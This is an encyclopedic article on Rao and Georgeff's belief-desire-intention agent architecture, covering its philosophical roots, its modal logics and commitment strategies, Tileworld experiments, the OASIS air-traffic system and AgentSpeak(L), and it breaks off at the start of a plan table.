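# Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent architecture

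## Where the architecture came from and why it has three states

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture is a design for software agents, which are programs that sense a changing environment and act on it to reach objectives. A BDI agent keeps three kinds of information separate. Its beliefs are its information about the state of the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to and maintains over time. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed their version of the architecture in the 1990s at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne. There they wrote a logic for specifying such agents and worked on programs that applied the idea, including a system for sequencing aircraft into Sydney airport.

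A designer can use mental terms such as "belief" without supposing that the program has a mind. A belief can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions, and the word describes the role that the data plays in the program.

Rao received his doctorate from the University of Sydney in 1988 and became the institute's chief research scientist. He later moved into management consulting, led artificial intelligence worldwide for PwC, and is now a professor and programme head at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the university's profile *Anand Rao*. Georgeff had already helped to build the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first working BDI programs. He later founded a digital health company and held a professorship in Monash University's medical faculty, according to *Dr Michael Georgeff*, a page from the Melbourne hospital group Epworth.

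### Intentions as partial plans

The philosophy behind the architecture comes from Michael Bratman of Stanford University. When he began writing about intention in the early 1980s, most philosophers who discussed it reduced it to other things. On what he called the desire-belief model, intending to start the car is just having certain desires and certain beliefs about what starting it would achieve. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, objected that people are planners. They decide things in advance, sometimes by picking one of several options that their desires and beliefs support equally, and these decisions then guide their later conduct in a way that ordinary wishes do not.

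In his example, someone can reasonably want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that doing both is impossible. It would be irrational to intend both with the same knowledge. Desires can conflict, but intentions have to fit together into one plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true, because otherwise they are no use for coordinating what the person does.

Bratman developed this into a full theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In that theory, intentions are elements of partial plans, which fix an end but leave the details open until circumstances are clearer. Bratman uses "plan" for the state of mind of having settled on something, whereas BDI programmers later used it for a recipe written in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention,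 because it need not involve any commitment to act. An intention controls conduct, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and informs further reasoning about means. Someone who can commit in this way has a decision ready when there is no time to think, and can carry out long projects and coordinate with other people.

Intentions appealed to computer scientists because they reduce the deliberation an agent has to do. Rao and Georgeff illustrate this in a 1991 conference paper, *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, with Phil, a member of the House of Representatives. If Phil intends to become rich and famous, he has to work out how, which may lead him to compare running for the House with running for the Senate. If he already intends to run for the Senate, he doesn't consider running for the House. An existing intention thus gives an agent a problem to solve and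 narrows the options for solving it. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already sketched an architecture based on this effect for agents with limited time and computing power.

Philosophers still dispute whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that a human intention is a suitably placed desire-belief pair, and that familiar powers of desire, such as directing attention, explain the facts Bratman cites. But he concedes that engineers could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made up of beliefs and desires, so a software designer can treat intention as a separate state even if Sinhababu is right about humans.

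Another objection applies more directly to machines. Bratman defended the habit of sticking to plans by pointing to its long-run benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that this amounts to recommending a pattern of reasoning that is irrational in some of the cases where it applies. An agent that keeps to its intentions will sometimes do worse than one that reconsiders, so a designer has to measure how often this happens and how much worse the agent does.

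Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) gave one of the first logical treatments of the theory. It defines intention in terms of beliefs and goals over time. Roughly, an agent intends something if it has chosen it as a goal and will keep that goal until it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) instead treats intention as a separate element of the model, with equal standing to belief and goal. This lets a designer choose whichever rule for dropping intentions suits the application.

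### The argument from air traffic

Four years later Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), argued for the three states on grounds that owe little to philosophy. They asked what a program must keep track of if it is to manage the aircraft arriving at an airport. Such a program estimates arrival times, works out a good landing sequence, assigns new times to fit the sequence, issues directives to pilots and checks that they comply. The authors list six features of this job, which they find in many other real-time applications too:

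1. The environment can develop in many ways. The wind, for instance, shifts unpredictably.
2. The system can do many different things, such as asking an aircraft to change speed, lengthen or shorten its path, or hold.
3. The system has many objectives at once, and they may not be jointly achievable: land flight QF001 at 19:00, land QF003 at 19:01, and get the most out of the runway.
4. The best action depends on the state of the environment and not on the internal state of the computer.
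5. Sensing is local. The system receives wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times.
6. The environment changes about as fast as the system can compute and act, so the wind may turn while the program is still calculating a landing sequence, or while an aircraft is flying to meet its slot.

Rao and Georgeff model the possible courses of events as a branching tree. Each node is either a choice the system makes or a chance event, and some paths through the tree achieve particular objectives, with payoffs attached where needed. The program needs a selection function to pick what it does next, and they ask what information that function requires.

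The program needs current information about the wind and the traffic, since the best action depends on both. No single reading covers the whole wind field, so the program has to store this information and update it after each new reading. Rao and Georgeff call the stored information the system's "beliefs" rather than its "knowledge" because it may be false, for example when a sensor is less accurate than the programmer assumed.

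Because the system has several objectives, some of them incompatible, the procedure also needs information about which ones are current and what priority or payoff each has. This information makes up the desires.

A decision theorist would accept the argument so far. The system needs intentions because the world can change while it is choosing or acting. A faster, rougher selection function reduces the risk that the wind will shift while the function is running. If the wind shifts later, while the aircraft is flying the chosen path, Rao and Georgeff reject two standard responses. Classical decision theory would have the system choose again, which takes time and allows another change during the calculation. An ordinary computer program would finish the chosen procedure even if it no longer made sense. A middle course is to reconsider only when something significant has happened. This requires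 the program to remember what it last decided, and its intentions are this stored output of the selection function.

Rao and Georgeff claim "the necessity (though not the adequacy)" of the three states in such domains. They report that classical decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs all three, while researchers in sociology and distributed artificial intelligence (the study of systems with many cooperating programs) doubted that three were enough.

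The argument answers the decision theorists only where the environment can change before the program finishes choosing. If a program can recompute the best landing sequence in an instant, storing an intention saves no time, and faster hardware makes this true of more problems. Rao and Georgeff also assume that the system can recognise a significant change instantly. If checking whether a change matters takes as long as choosing again, storing the intention again saves no time.

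Rao and Georgeff make a weaker case for desires than for beliefs. They come close to admitting this when they note that a program could generate its objectives with a function whenever it needs them, without storing any. They establish only that the selection procedure must get information about objectives from somewhere. They also don't insist that the finished program contain three identifiable data structures. They recommend that arrangement because it helps when the system has to communicate with people or other programs, and because they expect it to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify.

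Rao and Georgeff claim only that the three states are necessary, and so concede that an agent may need more. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, in *The BOID Architecture*, later added obligations as a fourth component, with mechanisms for settling conflicts among the four. This could be useful at an airport with a night curfew, which the agent may have to respect whether or not doing so serves any of its desires.

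### From a decision tree to possible worlds

Decision theory was the most developed approach to choosing under uncertainty, and Rao and Georgeff wanted to show that their three states could represent everything in a decision theorist's model. They did this by converting decision trees into possible worlds.

A possible world is one way things might be. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single line of events. In Rao and Georgeff's, each world is a tree of possible futures. Having several worlds represents the agent's uncertainty about the facts, while the branches within each world represent the choices open to it. An ordinary decision tree combines both in a single tree.

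The conversion removes the chance nodes from a decision tree. Starting at the root, it makes one copy of the tree for each state that a chance node could produce. In each copy, it deletes that node and connects the incoming arc to whatever follows in that state. It repeats this until only choices and outcomes remain. Each finished copy is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the states used to produce it.

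A made-up case, smaller than the authors' own, shows the steps. An aircraft must fly its last leg either fast or slow, and the choice has to come before anyone knows the wind. Strong wind has probability 0.3 and light wind 0.7. Flying fast pays 9 in strong wind and 4 in light wind. Flying slow pays 1 and 9. Without its chance nodes the tree becomes two worlds:

| World | Probability | Payoff for flying fast | Payoff for flying slow |
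|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | 0.3 | 9 | 1 |
| Light wind | 0.7 | 4 | 9 |

The original tree has two chance nodes, one after each choice, but the conversion makes one copy of the tree for each state of the wind. Splitting the tree node by node would also produce a world where the wind is strong if the aircraft flies fast and light if it flies slow. Rao and Georgeff warn that this method produces such invalid worlds.

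The probabilities now belong to the belief-accessible worlds, those compatible with what the agent believes at that moment. The payoffs belong to the desire-accessible worlds, which at this stage are the same two trees. To choose between the branches the agent needs a decision rule. Expected utility weights each payoff by its probability:

- fast: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5
- slow: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6

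The agent flies slow under that rule. If it uses the maximin rule instead, it compares the worst cases, which are 4 for fast and 1 for slow, and flies fast.

The agent forms the intention-accessible worlds by removing every branch it has not chosen from the desire worlds. Under expected utility, both worlds keep only the slow branch, worth 1 in strong wind and 9 in light. Under maximin, both keep only the fast branch, worth 9 in strong wind and 4 in light. Expected utility leaves the strong-wind world with the worse of its two branches because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it cannot fly fast in one and slow in the other. The agent therefore applies the decision rule to the whole tree and uses the result in every world.

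If the agent could read the wind before choosing, it could intend to fly fast in strong wind and slow in light wind, for an expected payoff of 9. Phil's problem has the same structure, because he can commission an opinion poll before choosing his race. Rao and Georgeff give him payoffs of 300 for winning a Senate seat, 200 for keeping his safe House seat and 100 for losing the Senate race. If Phil maximizes expected value, he forms a conditional intention to take the poll, then stand for the Senate if a majority approves and for the House otherwise. If he uses maximin, he intends to stand for the House whatever the poll shows, because 200 is better than the 100 he would get if he lost the Senate race.

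Phil could also retire, and he knows he could, but he does not seriously consider it. Retirement is therefore a branch in his belief worlds but is missing from his goal worlds. In their 1991 papers, Rao and Georgeff use the term "goals" where in 1995 they use "desires", and the two terms differ in meaning. A goal is a desire that the agent has chosen, that is consistent with its other goals, and that the agent believes it can achieve.

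A decision theorist with good estimates thus loses nothing by moving to possible worlds. But designers often lack such estimates, and for those cases Rao and Georgeff reduce the numbers to yes or no. An agent either believes a proposition or does not, and the same goes for desiring and intending it. In the wind example, an agent without the 0.3 and the 0.7 believes only that the wind may be strong or may be light, so it can no longer calculate that flying slow has the higher expected payoff. The logic can still specify which combinations of belief, goal and intention an agent may hold, and when it should drop an intention.

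## Specifying an agent in logic and choosing how firmly it commits

Rao and Georgeff built their 1991 logic on CTL*, a logic for reasoning about programs whose execution can branch, and added operators for belief, goal and intention.

### Time trees and the three operators

Rao and Georgeff call each world's tree of possible futures a time tree. It has a single past, and labels on its branches show whether an action succeeded or failed. Failures are labeled because a failed attempt also changes the world. In their example, a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails creates a different situation from one who never tried.

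Two operators describe the paths through a tree. The formula optional(ψ) is true at a point if ψ holds on at least one path leading from it, and inevitable(ψ) is true if ψ holds on all of them. Both combine with the usual temporal logic symbols ◇ ("eventually"), □ ("always") and U ("until"). If John visits London on some paths but not others, then optional(◇ John visits London) is true and inevitable(◇ John visits London) is false.

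BEL(φ) is true at a given moment if φ is true in every world that is belief-accessible at that moment. GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) are defined in the same way over goal-accessible and intention-accessible worlds. If an agent has two belief-accessible worlds, one where the wind is strong and one where it is light, it believes neither that the wind is strong nor that it is light. But if both worlds contain a path on which flight QF001 lands at 19:00, the agent believes that this landing is an option.

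### What an agent must believe about its goals

A goal, unlike a desire, must be something the agent believes it can achieve. Rao and Georgeff enforce this with a condition they call strong realism, which requires every belief-accessible world to have a goal-accessible sub-world. A sub-world is a time tree with some branches removed and everything else unchanged. A parallel condition requires every goal-accessible world to have an intention-accessible sub-world. The agent thus narrows the futures it believes possible to those it wants, and then to those it intends to bring about.

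Rao and Georgeff use strong realism to derive the axiom GOAL(α) → BEL(α), where α is a formula about options. Suppose every goal world has a path on which QF001 lands at 19:00. Every belief world contains one of these goal worlds, and therefore such a path, so the agent believes the landing is an option. The same reasoning fails for inevitability, because a goal world may lack some branches of the belief world that contains it, and an outcome that is only optional in the belief world can then be inevitable in the goal world. An agent can therefore have the goal that the flight will definitely land at 19:00 while believing only that it could.

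Cohen and Levesque had used a different condition, which they called realism. It requires every goal-accessible world to also be belief-accessible. This yields the axiom BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ), so an agent that is sure the sun will rise has the sunrise as a goal. Rao and Georgeff regard this as overcommitment. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, warn against comparing the two axioms directly, although they look almost like converses. Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot express options, because real time does not branch in it.

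### The side-effect problem

If an agent believes that having a tooth filled always causes pain, and it intends to have a tooth filled, its logic should not imply that it also intends the pain.

An agent might have a single belief world, b1, in which it can go to the dentist or stay at home. If it goes, it gets a filling and feels pain, and if it stays at home it gets neither. Strong realism requires a goal world inside b1. Cutting off the stay-at-home branch produces one, g1, which contains both the filling and the pain. If g1 were the only goal world, pain would be a goal, because it would be true in every goal world.

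Rao and Georgeff avoid this by allowing another goal world, g2, in which the agent has the filling and feels no pain. The agent now has the filling in both goal worlds but feels pain in only one, so only the filling is a goal. The intention worlds follow the same pattern, with i1 inside g1 and i2 inside g2, so the agent intends the filling but not the pain. It still believes the pain is coming, so it can decide to bring a strong painkiller.

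The world g2 does not fit inside any belief world, since the agent is certain that painless fillings do not happen. The solution therefore relies on a goal world that the agent believes to be impossible. Strong realism permits this because it requires a matching goal world for every belief world, but not the reverse. However, strong realism doesn't require g2, so an agent whose only goal world is g1 can satisfy all the axioms and intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff prove only that an agent can believe in a side effect without intending it, and a designer who wants such an agent has to provide the extra worlds.

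This still improves on Cohen and Levesque's treatment, in which the agent avoids intending the pain only if it later stops believing that pain will follow. In the 1991 logic, the agent need not intend the pain, however strongly or long it holds that belief.

Other unwanted goals remain. If an agent has both φ and "φ implies ψ" as goals, it also has ψ as a goal, and the same holds for intentions. The agent also believes, wants and intends every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all worlds, including the accessible ones. For example, it intends that tomorrow it will either rain or not rain. It also intends anything that follows from its intentions by logic alone. Rao and Georgeff mention a partial remedy, Brian Chellas's weaker semantics, but keep the standard one.

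### The asymmetry thesis and the choice of a system

Strong realism has another drawback, which concerns what Bratman called the asymmetry thesis. The thesis holds that it is irrational for an agent to intend to do something it believes it will not do, but that it can be rational to intend something without believing it will do it. Rao and Georgeff extended the thesis to goals. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* summarises the extended thesis as requiring that a rational agent have no goals inconsistent with its beliefs, while allowing its beliefs to be incomplete with respect to its goals. Rao and Georgeff drew nine principles from the thesis, and Bordini and Moreira's *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages* later used these principles to examine a BDI programming language.

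Rao and Georgeff concede in a second 1991 paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, that their first logic captures only a weak form of the thesis. To see the difficulty in the airport example, suppose an aircraft can make its 19:00 slot in light wind but not in strong wind, and the agent doesn't know which wind it will meet. The strong-wind belief world has no path on which the aircraft makes the slot. Strong realism requires a goal world inside that belief world, so this goal world has no such path either. The agent therefore cannot have the slot as a goal until it has ruled out strong wind. This severely restricts a program that has to work with uncertain wind readings.

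A rule called weak realism removes the restriction. It requires only that the agent not believe its goal to be impossible, which it satisfies as long as at least one world is both belief-accessible and goal-accessible. The three rules give different answers in the two cases:

| Rule | What it requires | Must a certain sunrise be a goal? | Can an uncertain landing slot be a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
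| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Whatever the agent believes is also a goal | Yes | Yes |
| Strong realism | The agent believes its goals are options | No | No |
| Weak realism | The agent does not believe its goals are impossible | No | Yes |

By 1995 Rao and Georgeff no longer thought one set of axioms had to suit every agent. They combined the ways the sets of accessible worlds can overlap with the ways the trees in one set can relate to the trees in another, and obtained twelve BDI systems. A designer would choose the one with the properties the agent needs. If the agent has to respect the asymmetry thesis and avoid intending side effects, Rao and Georgeff recommend a system in which the belief, desire and intention worlds overlap pairwise, as in weak realism.

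### Three commitment strategies

The conditions so far concern a single moment. Rao and Georgeff add further axioms to connect intentions to later events. One of these, INTEND(does(e)) → does(e), states that an agent performs any basic action it intends, though the environment determines whether the action succeeds. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might reasonably delay the action.

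Another axiom rules out infinite deferral:

INTEND(φ) → inevitable(◇¬INTEND(φ))

Under this axiom, the agent eventually stops intending whatever it intends, either because it has succeeded or for some other reason. As written, the axiom conflicts with the semantics, under which the agent always intends every logical truth and so can never stop intending one. Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting the axiom to formulas about actions, so that it doesn't apply to intentions to maintain some condition indefinitely. Any restriction that also excluded logical truths would remove the conflict.

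A commitment strategy is the rule for which changes of belief or goal make an agent drop an intention. The three strategies in the 1991 paper share one form:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U X )

An agent that intends φ to come about keeps that intention, on every path, until X is true. The strategies differ only in X:

| Strategy | X | The agent keeps the intention until |
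|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is an option |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

Suppose an agent intends to land QF001 at 19:00 and the wind turns against the flight. A single-minded agent drops the intention when it stops believing that the flight can land at that time. An open-minded agent does the same, because under strong realism it cannot keep a goal that it no longer believes achievable. It also drops the intention if the controllers reassign the slot and landing at 19:00 is no longer a goal.

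Blind commitment constrains an agent's beliefs as well as its intentions. In this logic, an intention requires a matching goal, and a goal requires a belief that it is achievable. A blindly committed agent can therefore keep its intention only by continuing to believe that the flight can make the slot, whatever the wind readings are. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff described the blind agent as one that refuses any change of belief or desire that would conflict with its commitments.

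Designers can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff were interested, for example, in an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent may change its aims but sticks to a chosen method as long as it believes the method can work.

### What the axioms guarantee

A blindly committed agent that obeys the rule against infinite deferral will always come to believe that it has succeeded. This is part (a) of Rao and Georgeff's Theorem 1:

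INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(◇BEL(φ))

The proof takes two steps:

1. Assume the agent intends that φ will inevitably come about. By the axiom of blind commitment, there are two possibilities on each path: the agent keeps the intention until it believes φ, or it keeps the intention forever. The second is possible because "until" in this logic does not require X ever to become true.
2. By the axiom against infinite deferral, the agent drops the intention at some point on every path. This excludes keeping it forever, so on every path the agent eventually believes φ.

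The same conclusion holds for single-minded and open-minded agents, but each needs an extra premise. The single-minded agent must keep believing that φ is an option until it believes φ, and the open-minded agent must keep φ as a goal until then. If the agent's beliefs are also true, φ comes about, but Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that real agents can hardly guarantee true beliefs about the future.

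Rao and Georgeff judge these results less useful than one would like, for two reasons. The proof never uses the axiom that links intention to action, so the theorem implies that even an agent that never acts on its intentions would come to believe it had succeeded. The extra premises for the other two strategies concern how the world will unfold, and an agent in the middle of events cannot make them true.

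Their next theorem is that a single-minded agent will come to believe φ if it performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about reaching φ after each one. The second condition is reasonable in what they call "a world free of surprises", but not at an airport, where the wind shifts without warning.

The branching structure solves an older puzzle about a girl called Little Nell, who is in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her and is confident of succeeding, so he concludes that she will be safe and drops the intention. Meyer and colleagues explain that a logic with only one future can lead to this mistake. In a branching logic, the rescuer believes that there is a path on which she is safe, but she may die on other paths, so he has no reason to stop.

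### How often to reconsider

The commitment axioms determine which changes release an agent from an intention, but not how often the agent should stop to check for them. An agent that rarely reconsiders its intentions is called bold, and one that often does is called cautious.

David Kinny and Georgeff compared the two policies in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had built for testing agents. In the original, an agent pushes tiles into holes while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff left out the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the maximum possible score, and ran five games for each data point. The most cautious agent replanned after every step,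 an intermediate one after four steps, and the bold one only after completing its whole plan. They also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

Bold agents did best when planning took a long time. Their advantage shrank as planning became quicker and the world changed faster, because a bold agent would keep walking towards a hole that no longer existed. Kinny and Georgeff then let the agents replan whenever the target hole vanished, and the bold agent became the most effective throughout. In the logic's terms, the improved agent drops its intention once the goal is no longer an option, as a single-minded agent does, and otherwise keeps its plan.

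The simulation made this easy because the agent had perfect knowledge of the grid and didn't need to take time to check whether its target had vanished. An air traffic system that receives wind readings from only a few aircraft lacks such complete information. Each plan in the simulation also covered only one hole, so an agent never had to give up a long plan that was still partly useful.

Pollack's group repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and build stockpiles, and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. A committed agent screened out new options that conflicted with its current goals. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports results for 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of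 change, but the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest- and fastest-changing worlds.

The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, then peaked and declined. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world an agent loses more by stopping to think, but it also completes fewer of its tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity hurts it more. In the slowest world an agent usually has time to consider everything, and in the fastest both agents fail at nearly everything.

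All these agents had a fixed policy, which requires the designer to know in advance how fast the world will change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge built an agent that decides at run time whether to reconsider its intentions. On their 20 × 20 grid, the agent divides the average distance to a location by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps moving if its current target is closer than the result, and reconsiders otherwise. When planning took no time, this adaptive agent was more effective than both fixed agents at every rate of change. The bold agent did better than the cautious one when the world changed slowly, and worse when it changed faster.

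As planning took longer, the adaptive agent's effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, and the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. However, the experimenters gave it the statistics on how often holes appear and assumed that these never changed, whereas a deployed agent would have to learn them.

These comparisons rank BDI agents against one another but don't measure how far the best one falls short of optimal behaviour. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure that gap with a Markov decision process, a model from which a program can compute the best action for every possible state of the world. The number of states grows too quickly for this to work on most grids, because any square may contain a hole. A 4 × 4 Tileworld has about a million states and a 7 × 7 one about 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations,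 such as considering only the three nearest holes.

On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation outperformed the BDI agent even when the agent's replanning took no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better in slowly changing worlds and was never worse, even though its planning took time. Simari and Parsons call their approximations "somewhat crude" and the work preliminary, so better approximations might close the gap on the larger grid. The result on the small grid is clearer. When a program can come close to computing the best action for every state, it outperforms a BDI agent.

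## Writing and running an agent: the interpreter and AgentSpeak(L)

In 1995, Rao and Georgeff ruled out running a BDI agent by giving its specification to a theorem prover and having the program do whatever it can prove it should do. A proof can take an unlimited amount of time, and the aircraft keep moving while the program searches for one. They kept theorem proving for the design stage, when a designer can reason about an agent before it runs, and wrote a separate program to run the agent.

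### What a computer can work out from the logic

Many system builders doubted that the logics were useful even at the design stage, because the logics lacked complete sets of axioms and efficient procedures. Rao and Georgeff (1998) answered much of this objection in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*. For a family of branching-time BDI logics, they gave axioms that yield all the valid formulas and no others. They also gave procedures for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable (true in some model) or valid (true in every model), which are no more complex than those for the underlying temporal logic.

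The full logic, built on CTL*, got its first complete axioms in 2000 through a translation into the μ-calculus, a standard logic for describing concurrent programs. The μ-calculus can express everything the basic BDI logic can, and more.

A designer who already has a model of the agent needs model checking, which determines whether a formula is true of that model. In 1993 Rao and Georgeff published an algorithm for this that runs in polynomial time but requires every world to have a finite number of time points. It suits a decision tree, which ends, but not a controller that runs indefinitely. La Torre and Parlato's *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (2020) removed the restriction by describing each world as a finite set of states with transitions that can loop.

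They proved that model checking is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and the known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case.

The running time of La Torre and Parlato's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of possible worlds. In their example, a robot fetches beer and answers the door, but doesn't know at first whether there is beer in the refrigerator or a person at the door. These two unknowns produce four belief worlds. Ten independent unknowns would produce 1,024, so a designer who wants to check a model this way has to limit the number of uncertainties.

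### The 1995 interpreter

The program that runs the agent has a data structure for each of the three states and a queue of events. It repeats this cycle:

1. An option generator reads the event queue and lists the options.
2. A deliberation procedure selects some of them.
3. The interpreter adds the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, the agent performs it.
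5. The interpreter adds any outside events that occurred during the cycle to the queue.
6. It drops desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. It drops those that have become impossible.

The last two steps release an intention on the same grounds as single-minded commitment.

Rao and Georgeff describe this version as an idealization that follows the theory but is not practical. Its beliefs, desires and intentions include all their logical consequences, so the interpreter would need a theorem prover. The first two steps also might not finish in time. To make the interpreter practical, Rao and Georgeff limited what the agent can represent.

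A practical agent stores only plain facts about the present, such as "the wind at this waypoint is 30 knots". It cannot store "if the wind is strong, the flight will be late" or "the wind is strong or light", so an agent that is unsure of the wind can only leave the fact out.

The agent uses plans that a programmer has written in advance, rather than working out from first principles how to reach its objectives. Each plan has an invocation condition (the event that triggers it), a precondition (the situation in which it applies) and a body (the actions and subgoals to carry out). The agent finds its options by comparing events and beliefs with the plans' conditions, which is much faster than proving that a course of action will work.

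An agent keeps its adopted plans on a stack. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the agent puts a plan for that subgoal on top, completes it and returns to the plan below, much as a program handles subroutines. An agent can have several stacks, and can run them in parallel or suspend some. In the logic, intention worlds contain whole paths into the future, but the interpreter generates these paths only as needed.

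An optional procedure at the end of the cycle controls commitment by determining which changes to the intentions go into the event queue. The option generator responds only to those changes, so a designer can make an agent more or less committed without writing an axiom into the program.

This simplified interpreter describes the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor, the Distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System (dMARS). *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) gives a PRS plan for checking an aircraft's progress. The aircraft's arrival at a checkpoint triggers the plan, which applies if the agent has an estimated arrival time and a permitted error. The plan's body subtracts the estimated time from the actual one. If the difference is within the permitted error, the plan ends. Otherwise, the agent constructs a new plan for the flight. As written,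 the plan never responds to an early aircraft, because the difference is then negative and always within the permitted error, so the agent would need another plan for that case.

PRS also has metalevel plans, which operate on the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. A programmer can write one to choose among several applicable plans, or to limit how much reasoning the agent does before it acts.

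### OASIS at Sydney airport

OASIS, the aircraft-sequencing system for Sydney, was the main test of this design. It advised the Flow Director, the controller who regulates the stream of arriving aircraft and could override its recommendations. By August 1991, the opposition's aviation spokesman had asked in the federal parliament what studies supported the project, according to Australian Aviation's *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (1991).

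Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, which predicted its landing time, monitored its progress and planned its speed and path. A few global agents handled tasks that concerned all the aircraft, such as computing the landing sequence and modelling the wind. Rao and Georgeff report that up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once.

Ljungberg and Lucas illustrate the system with three aircraft of the same type, which must land at least three minutes apart on one runway:

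| Aircraft | Landing time without instructions | Assigned time | Descent speed (normally 300 knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 01:01 | 01:00 | 320 knots |
| N | 01:02 | 01:03 | 280 knots |
| S2 | 01:03 | 01:06 | 260 knots |

This sequence causes four minutes of delay in total. If S1 kept its original time, the other two would have to land a minute later and the total would be six.

If aircraft N then reaches a radio beacon one minute late, its agent cancels the instruction to slow down, and the aircraft still lands at 01:03. If the aircraft were too late for any change of speed or path to work, the agent would ask the sequencer for a new time, and S2 would have to move as well. The agent thus tries other ways to meet the landing time, several if necessary, before giving it up.

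The sequencer likewise keeps the whole landing order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone does not trigger a new calculation, although it would under classical decision theory.

Rao and Georgeff also describe OASIS in terms of possible worlds, with a belief world for each wind speed at a waypoint and a branch for each trajectory the aircraft could fly. The running program contains no such worlds or branches. Its agents store current facts, and their plans include only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the programmers made part of the choice of trajectory when they wrote the plans.

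Some of the hardest computation in OASIS also took place outside the BDI machinery. The sequencer used a conventional search algorithm that could return its best sequence so far whenever the system needed an answer. Any aircraft the search had not yet placed went to the end in order of arrival. Good sequences from OASIS would therefore be evidence for the search algorithm as well as for the agent architecture.

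In 1992 OASIS ran only in simulation, on samples of Sydney's peak traffic with 65 arrivals over three and a half hours. By 1995 it was receiving live radar data in trials alongside the existing system. The prototype completed its operational tests in April 1995, according to an undated product description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*. The institute was then developing a commercial version called HORIZON, which it expected to release in late 1997.

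None of these accounts describes OASIS in regular use or gives figures for the delay it saved in the trials. FlightGlobal reported that Airservices Australia, the country's air traffic authority, later introduced a sequencing programme at Sydney based on another tool, Maestro. In 1992, Ljungberg and Lucas had listed Maestro among the conventional systems that OASIS was meant to improve on, partly because Maestro handled only one runway. FlightGlobal doesn't say why Airservices chose Maestro, so it is unclear whether OASIS performed worse, cost more or was no longer available.

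### The air-combat simulator

The institute also used the approach to model fighter pilots in an air-combat simulator. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. They attribute such gains to a language that lets users express what they know without low-level programming. Because each plan has its own trigger and precondition, a user can also add a plan for a special case without rewriting the others.

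The explanation is plausible, but the figure comes from the builders, who describe no controlled comparison, such as having a second team rewrite the FORTRAN rules as a well-organised conventional program. That might also have made changes much faster. The customer did stay with the approach. According to Levick (2023), in *AOS drives AI innovation*, a company that emerged from the institute continued the air-combat work for Australia's defence science organisation and released its own BDI platform, JACK, in 1997.

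### AgentSpeak(L)

PRS and dMARS worked, but no one had an exact account of how their data structures related to the logic. Rao approached the problem from the programming side in *AgentSpeak(L)* (1996), which reduces these systems to a small language with formal rules for running it. A plan in the language has three parts:

triggering event : context ← body

The triggering event is the addition or removal of a belief or a goal. The context lists conditions that must follow from the agent's current beliefs, and the body is a sequence of actions and subgoals. Rao's example is a robot that clears waste paper from a road with four lanes and must stay out of any lane that has a car in it. It has three plans:

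| Plan | Triggering event | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
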